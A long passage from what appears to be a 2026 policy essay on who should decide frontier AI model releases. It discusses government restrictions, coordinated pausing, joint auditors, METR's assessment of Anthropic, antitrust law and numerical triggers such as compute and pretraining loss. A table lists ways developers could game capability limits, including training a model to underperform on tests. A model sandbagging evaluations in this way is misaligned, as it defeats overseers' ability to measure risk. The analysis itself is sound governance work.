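According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this about the old safeguards too, it is unclear why Anthropic had to withdraw the models. The new classifier or the promises may have changed the outcome. Commerce published neither CAISI's results nor the standard Lutnick applied, so other developers could not tell from the case how strong their safeguards would need to be.

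### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House's cybersecurity policy office and its science and technology policy office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

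OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The administration would approve customers case by case, but it was unclear what made a customer eligible, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

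CAISI then ran more tests, and officials met with the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government approved a broad launch in early July and that OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July. The restriction had lasted less than two weeks.

The government cited security concerns but never announced a finding that GPT-5.6 was too dangerous, and it published no criteria for imposing or lifting the restriction. OpenAI could make its case only in private meetings. It was legally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models. Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit, telling Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in Trump's order.

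### Licensing without a licence

The administration finalised its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, can see the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices on 1 September to obtain information about the framework, its participants and its legal basis.

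Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In his view, the government now sets the standards for powerful models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public may have them, though no single step amounted to licensing. Conner returned to the subject that October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal publication Lawfare. It was still unclear then which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models.

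Conner's description seems right, except that a real licence also protects the company that holds it. Developers now carry much of the burden of a licensing system with little of the certainty. Anthropic let the government help test Fable's safeguards before the launch and lost the model three days after the launch. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, said the government had "cleared" Fable, but no American agency had the authority to give a clearance that would bind the Commerce Department.

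### Politics and secrecy

Critics of government control worry most that officials will use it against companies they dislike. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Conner also imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in, or giving one political party early access before an election.

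None of this proves that the June decision was political. The government also restrained OpenAI two weeks later, though more gently, and officials may have been sincerely worried about Amazon's report. But without a published finding, neither Anthropic nor the public could rule out a political motive. Other developers that had signed a release agreement would have had the same difficulty, and might have suspected that the next finding would depend on which developers the White House favoured.

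The James Madison Institute concludes that if officials can stop releases, they will eventually use that power for political ends. It would prefer developers to show new models voluntarily to CAISI a few weeks before launch. This would work only for companies willing to cooperate. The absence of a licensing law also did not prevent the June withdrawal. The government used export law, which gave the developer fewer protections than a purpose-built law could.

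A proposal in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, gives an example of such protections. Congress would create a review agency, and the government would bear the burden of proof. A restriction could continue only if someone independent validated the finding and the agency explained it in writing. Courts could review the agency's orders, which would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Conner would also require disclosure and let Congress vote to overturn a restriction. American courts might require some of these protections anyway if they decided that AI models' outputs are protected speech.

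Under such rules, the government might still have been able to act quickly in June. It would then have had to write down what was wrong with Fable's safeguards, and an independent tester could have checked whether older models produced the same results. Anthropic made a first comparison on the day the letter arrived, so the check need not take months. But a stricter burden of proof makes the government more likely to fail to stop a dangerous model, particularly when the only good evidence is classified and the government is reluctant to show it to a court.

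Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models on them and the scores would become meaningless. But the agency could keep the tasks secret and still publish the threshold, the deadline for a decision and the name of the person who makes it. A Semafor columnist defended the White House by suggesting that the science of testing is so immature that there is not yet much to hide. That may be true, but then it is unclear what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet, which makes the government's power over releases harder to justify.

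### Expertise and foreign developers

A government also needs people who can test these models properly. The Washington defence think tank CNAS (2025) warned that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise and that the government was trying to catch up. Trump's June order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have to build the classified benchmark.

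Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power would help CAISI, but it would also make CAISI dependent on a company whose models it is supposed to judge. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) recommends that Congress fund lasting government expertise and secure testing facilities. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders do the testing while the government keeps the power to decide. Officials would then need enough expertise to recognise a bad assessment, which is less than they would need to test the models well themselves.

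The most difficult problem is foreign developers. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the American framework leaves out open models, and its voluntary approach was never meant for Chinese companies. Within days of the June withdrawal, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. Transformer did not think the model had matched Mythos, but an American order could not have prevented its release. The EU can act against any developer that offers a model in its market, wherever the company is based, but not against copies people have already downloaded.

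Defenders of government control reply that a delay is still valuable if the strongest models are American, because it gives people time to fix vulnerable software before foreign developers catch up. They can also point out that governments can bargain with one another. The United States could offer to restrain its own developers if China did the same. The two governments would then have to accept each other's word that a model was safe to release, or find an assessor they both trusted.

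## The view that outside evaluators or a joint body should decide

Developers that do not trust one another's findings, or a government's, could leave the decision to evaluators that do not sell models. Each developer could have its own outside evaluator, or all of them could accept one joint body. Supporters hope that these evaluators would be harder to satisfy than a developer's own staff and less political than a government department. They might also be acceptable in more countries. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to let the US Commerce Department judge its models, but it might accept a body that it had helped to set up.

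### Coordinated pausing

The coordinated pausing scheme of 2023 is still one of the most detailed plans of this kind. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, asked what developers should do when one of them discovers that a model has dangerous capabilities. They proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test every frontier model (a model close to or beyond the best existing ones) for dangerous capabilities.
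2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer, perhaps with an auditor's help.
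5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

This requires much more than a release agreement does, because one company's failed test can stop its competitors' training runs. Much therefore depends on which models count as "similar", but Alaga and Schuett leave that open, along with what counts as failing.

They describe four versions of the scheme, which give the power to decide to different people.

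| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody formally, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, who can claim contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
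| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

With a mutual auditor, every developer signs a contract with the same organisation. The contract allows the auditor to test all the developer's frontier models, using tests that the auditor writes and updates with advice from the developers. The developer promises to pause if its model fails, and allows the auditor to tell competitors about the failure. It also promises to pause if the auditor reports that a competitor's model has failed, and to resume only with the auditor's permission. The developers do not have to negotiate with one another or exchange secrets.

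The main advantage is that a pass means the same thing at every company, because the auditor applies the same tests and thresholds to all of them. Alaga and Schuett think this version is close to the best compromise between what society needs and what developers might accept, although they want the law to eventually require testing and pausing.

Developers could instead hire different auditors and agree to pause if any of them reports a failure. This would be easier to arrange, but the auditors would struggle to agree on a common threshold for different tests. A company might also abuse the arrangement by trying to trigger a pause, either to catch up if it had fallen behind or to hold its rivals back if it was in the lead.

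Any auditor also has to make sure that the model the developer releases is the one the auditor tested. In 2023, OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one that outsiders had examined. Alaga and Schuett suggest computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the tested model's weights. The company that supplies the computing power could then check the released model against that hash. Even a tiny update changes the hash, so the parties would have to agree in advance which updates need a new test.

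In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a broader organisation with both developers and evaluators as members. They proposed it because there was too little variety among evaluators, work was poorly divided between them, and incentives did not reward finding problems. A consortium could share out the testing and coordinate the response to a dangerous result. It would have more expertise than a single auditor, but the developers would belong to the organisation that judges them.

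### Design choices for a joint body

Developers would probably trust a body more if they helped to run it. But an employee of one developer who votes on another's model could cost a competitor billions of dollars, or could be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. Such a conflict of interest arose at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, where a manufacturer's vice-president who sat on the boiler committee helped to arrange an official letter that cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's product. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law over the letter. It seems wiser to let developers advise on the tests and leave determinations to people who work for none of them. If those people form a panel, it will also need a voting rule.

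An evaluator that charges a developer for each assessment has a reason to keep that developer happy. The parties could instead pay a fixed levy, which none of them could withhold after an unwelcome finding. Anthropic has accepted this argument, at least in principle. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

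A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, or try several and publish the most favourable report. Anthropic has proposed preventing this "evaluator shopping". Pooled funding would help, but not enough if each developer could still choose who received the money. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when researchers assigned them to factories at random and paid them from a central fund, among other changes. A joint body could similarly draw evaluators by lot from an approved list and require them to file every report with it, including unfavourable ones. Random assignment is less useful when only one or two organisations can do the work, as may be true for some biological risks.

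The agreement should also specify what access the evaluators will get. They may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, enough computing power to bring out its full ability, and staff who can answer questions. METR (2026) had ten business days to run its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview with an employee. This may be enough for a preliminary opinion, but a developer that had selected the information carelessly or dishonestly could easily have misled METR.

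Finally, the parties must decide whether the body's findings bind them. An advisory body can publish a warning and leave the developer to decide, as happens now. If the finding is binding, a developer that releases the model breaks its contract. Even then, as Alaga and Schuett point out, courts in many countries are reluctant to force a company to do what it promised, so it may only have to pay damages. If a launch is worth $3 billion and the penalty is $1 billion, the company makes $2 billion by breaking the contract. Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties tied to revenue and large enough to remove the profit. Cloud providers could also cut off the computing power of a company that ignored a pause, though this would work less well against a company with its own data centres.

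### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how models are trained and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to make the others do the same.

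Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. It was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and had begun talks with others. The announcement mentioned the White House accord's promise of external auditors. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not to depend on it financially. Its payments to Accenture are in some tension with the last criterion, although a large consulting firm presumably doesn't depend on one client.

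Embedding evaluators in the company matters most for dangers that arise before release. Anthropic's staff may use a new model for weeks to help build the next one before outsiders see it, and an evaluator who arrives shortly before the launch will miss that period. Evaluators also can't tell how much AI has accelerated research just by testing a model, because that depends on the company's computing power, hiring and working habits.

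Amodei gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying and reporting, which still leaves the decision with the company. Their access would be useful to a joint body with binding powers, but that body would have to be created separately.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

The best-documented dispute between a developer and an outside evaluator is about how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had accelerated the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explained that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading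 indicator, and thought Anthropic would have informed the public better by writing "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

METR knew this because it had investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Its team did the work of about two and a half full-time people, took no payment and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the team free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staffing figures, and data on training and computing power. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got better access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

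METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

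Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also cautioned that the benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to more complicated work.

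METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. One employee told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR considered this very loose evidence.

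It is unclear whether these figures meet Anthropic's threshold. The company's policy compares current progress with the progress it would make without significant help from AI, whereas METR compared it with Anthropic's past progress. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold of two. If progress has tripled instead, the same calculation gives 3/1.4, or about 2.1, which exceeds the threshold. Both results would be higher if AI was already helping noticeably in the earlier period.

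Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing about colleagues' findings. In its separate review of the August report, METR said only that an earlier crossing was plausible, and it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low.

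Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on progress it expected rather than progress it had observed, so it did not concede that any existing model had met the threshold. METR's report may have influenced the announcement, though Anthropic had already warned that it might soon cross the threshold.

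This is a fairly encouraging example of outside evaluation. Mowshowitz observed that METR's team had not expected such a large acceleration, so the access apparently taught them something. But an adjudicator in a release agreement would have had to answer yes or no, and METR had a divided team, a range with the threshold in the middle, and a definition it had not written. Better access had narrowed the dispute, but somebody would still have to interpret the rule and decide who gets the benefit of the doubt.

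### Who controls what evaluators publish

The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its broadest conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Brinsa, that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

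Anthropic's reason is plausible. If it has found a way to double the speed of research, publishing the method would speed up its competitors too, and could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the same facts would let outsiders judge whether METR was right, so redaction will tend to be heaviest where the public most needs the evidence.

Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the embedded evaluators at work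 and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time.

Anthropic's terms have become less restrictive. It could review and edit METR's summary for Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR, was written under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, and the review's conclusions did not change. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions. These terms prevent a developer from suppressing a finding, though it can still make the finding look poorly supported by redacting non-public evidence.

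Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists can form their own views. Outsiders could then recognise a competent evaluator and notice one that was too friendly to the company. Other developers could also learn which safety methods work, and they need to know this before they can agree on common standards. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time will prevent complete openness.

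A joint body would need some way to check findings when it cannot publish the evidence. It could have a second evaluator, also bound to secrecy, review the unredacted file. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report, which would serve a similar purpose, although legislators might leak it. Neither solution would satisfy a competitor that wanted to see the evidence itself, but competitors are the ones developers most want to keep it from.

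### Independence, income and staff

The most severe criticism of METR comes from Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, which are the developers' main product and can be worth a great deal. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through an intermediary, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

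METR's record partly eases the concern that an evaluator will be afraid to annoy the company it evaluates. In May it said that Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 was inadequate, and in November it said that the company's public report had understated the acceleration. But METR agreed both times that the risk itself was low, so Anthropic did not have to withdraw anything. Nobody yet knows what METR would do, or what Anthropic would do to METR, if a finding would prevent a launch.

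A release agreement could fix some of these weaknesses by guaranteeing access for as long as a developer remains a party, paying for computing power from the common levy, and barring people with close personal or financial ties from working on a case. Social ties would be harder to avoid, because the people who can do this work have often worked or studied with the people they would be judging. A body that excluded all of them might be independent but unable to tell when a developer was deceiving it.

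Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks and covered one kind of risk at one company. If six developers each produced four major models a year, and a joint body assessed each model for four kinds of risk, it would have to do 96 such assessments. That would take about 2,600 person-weeks, or roughly 55 people working full time. The companies could easily pay for this, but it would be hard to find 55 people with the right skills whom a developer had not already hired.

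Time may be a more serious problem than numbers. METR needed eleven weeks, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after METR's summary for Mythos 5.1. A body that started from nothing with each new model could still be writing its report when the next model came out. Embedded evaluators could avoid some of this delay because they would already know the company's data and only have to update their conclusions.

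### Whether rivals would accept one assessor

Alaga and Schuett expected developers to hesitate before giving one auditor so much power, particularly if its decisions involved subjective judgement. A company that pauses can lose billions of dollars and its place in the market. They thought developers might agree only if they trusted the auditor, the tests were objective enough, and their main competitors joined, and perhaps not even then. In 2023 they could name only one organisation that seemed able to do the job, ARC Evals, now METR.

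Letting an outside evaluator decide is less far-fetched now. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. The leading American developers would therefore be extending an existing relationship if they let METR decide. A Chinese developer might refuse because of these partnerships.

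A joint body could write one set of rules and send each question to a specialist, perhaps SecureBio for biology and METR for automated research, instead of doing all the testing itself. A Chinese institute could repeat the tests on American models, and an American institute could do the same for Chinese models. The precaution that Reuters described would make this harder. If people embedded at OpenAI may not also work at Anthropic, the body will have a separate team at each company. Nobody will have seen both companies' models, so nobody will be able to say whether the teams are equally strict. The parties could solve this by letting a few senior reviewers see everything, if those reviewers promised not to work for any developer for some years afterwards.

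Cotra's more basic concern, in the essay on transparency, is that scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. Outsiders who audit such claims may give the public more confidence than the science justifies. Cotra would rather they investigated the risks and produced new evidence. This is a good reason not to give a joint body binding power over every kind of danger at once. The body could start with binding power over hacking, where evaluators can watch a model break into a test system, and only advise on loss of control until the methods for measuring it improve.

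### Antitrust law

Even willing developers might have to abandon an agreement because of competition law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"). But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification, including output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce or sell. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an output restriction.

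Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. A developer that stops on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A direct pact among developers carries the most risk, because each promises the others to reduce supply. A mutual auditor is easier to defend. Each developer contracts separately with the auditor, which runs the tests and triggers any pause, so competitors need not discuss their plans with one another. But one company's failed test could still keep another company's product off the market, and a court might judge the arrangement by that effect rather than by its separate contracts.

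Commitments, notices to competitors, verification and penalties help an agreement work, but they also make it easier to attack in court because they are evidence that an agreement exists. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people who are not customers, but a company's lawyers would not want to rely on that possibility.

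A release agreement could reduce the exposure by holding back only the model that failed. Each developer would then follow a common safety standard, and one company's bad result would not stop the others. This would remove one of Felstead's objections to the mutual auditor, though competitors would still have agreed on conditions for keeping products off the market. The agreement would also provide less protection, since a rival's similar model could stay on sale until the body had tested it.

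Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union poses a similar problem because it prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Amodei, too, concedes that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support.

Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he thinks this is unlikely soon. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and could issue guidance on when they would judge a safety agreement by the rule of reason. That would make federal action less of a worry, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs seeking triple damages could still sue.

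## The view that a fixed numerical trigger should replace judgement

Developers, governments and outside evaluators all have to interpret evidence to decide whether a model is too dangerous. Some people would rather avoid this by having the parties to an agreement choose a measurable quantity and a limit in advance, and then hold back any model that exceeds the limit.

### The case for a number

OpenAI and The Midas Project could argue about what OpenAI's framework required because the company had worded it ambiguously. A number is much harder to reinterpret. If the limit is 100 and a model scores 104, the developer can complain that the limit is too low, but it can't easily claim to have respected it.

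A published limit also makes favouritism easier to spot, since anyone can see whether a government has restricted one company's model but not a rival's with the same score. If the limit applies to something the developer controls, such as the computing power used for training, the developer knows before paying for that training whether it will be able to sell the model.

Numbers are most useful between parties that distrust each other. American officials would probably not accept a Chinese institute's opinion that a Chinese model was safe, but they might accept a count of computer chips if their own inspectors did the counting.

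### A limit on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes this view furthest. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries that prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Nobody would have to judge whether a model of that scale was too dangerous to release, because training it would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

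The training limit that Scher and colleagues propose is far stricter than a release agreement. Developers used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 to train gpt-oss-120B, and anyone can already download both models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high could be disastrous. The limit therefore depends on a judgement about whether it is worse to set it too high or too low, though the parties would make that judgement before they had any particular model to consider.

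To check compliance, the coalition would track new AI chips through the few companies that make them, intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips, and inspectors would monitor how data centres use them. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to pass 10^22 operations, where approval is required, and about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. A secret project could therefore evade the approval requirement much more easily than the ban.

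The parties would have to change the limits later, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. They could do this through an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 would produce a model that would take 9 × 10^24 today, and the council would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 to keep it equally strict. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. Officials would then have to use judgement to decide which research is dangerous, because they could not decide that with a numerical limit.

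A milder proposal limits the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how each company could log every job its chips run, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

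But the parties would have to agree on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They admit that counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use the rest of their compute for safety, but companies could then dispute which work it covers.

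### What the number should measure

Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). The parties could also choose a quantity that measures what they fear more directly.

| Quantity | What it tracks | Who could verify it | How a developer could stay under the limit |
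|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Resources used, and ability only roughly | Inspectors who monitor chips | Train more efficiently, or let the model reason for longer when people use it |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before later training | An assessor with the raw model and its own secret text | Put more effort into later training |
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | One dangerous skill | An assessor with a version that doesn't refuse | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly |
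| Composite capability index | General ability | An assessor who can run all the benchmarks | Do badly on the benchmarks that count most |
| Research speed-up | How much AI helps to build its successors | Someone with access to the company's records | Choose a favourable baseline |

The quantities that outsiders can check most easily tend to be the least closely connected with danger. A composite index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* measures general ability reasonably well, but a model with a modest overall score could still be unusually good at virology. Research speed-up is much more closely connected with a specific danger, but measuring it requires comparing a company's progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

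Training compute has also become a worse guide to a model's ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI were mostly based on the assumption that more capable models would come from larger training runs, while companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. Longer reasoning can improve a model without a larger pretraining run.

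*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford, reports how far 166 experts agreed with 98 statements in autumn 2024. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, but they disagreed about what role compute limits should play. Some liked that outsiders can verify the limits, while others thought companies could game them and that they would soon be out of date. The experts also agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that companies should disclose when a model exceeds one, but not on what else a company should then do.

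Fewer than half of the 379 people invited to take the survey did so, and none of its questions directly addressed whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may have made them look more popular than they are. Still, the respondents' main reservation seems sound. It suggests using compute to decide which models need a closer look, as the EU's AI Act does, and leaving the final decision to something else.

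### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the unit

Both companies have published figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

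In November, OpenAI reported that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If an agreement set the limit at a 50% success rate, whether OpenAI exceeded it would depend on which tasks the parties had chosen.

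Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up were a fixed trigger, METR's figure of 1.97 would fall just below it, and a measurement error of less than 2% could determine whether the threshold was met.

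In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models using a different unit, pretraining loss. To measure it, a developer gives a model text it has not seen. At each point, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so a model that predicts better has a lower loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

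GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these figures mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70.

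He wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The loss is a number, but someone would still have to judge whether the monitoring was good enough to continue.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. OpenAI's models differed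 even more:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

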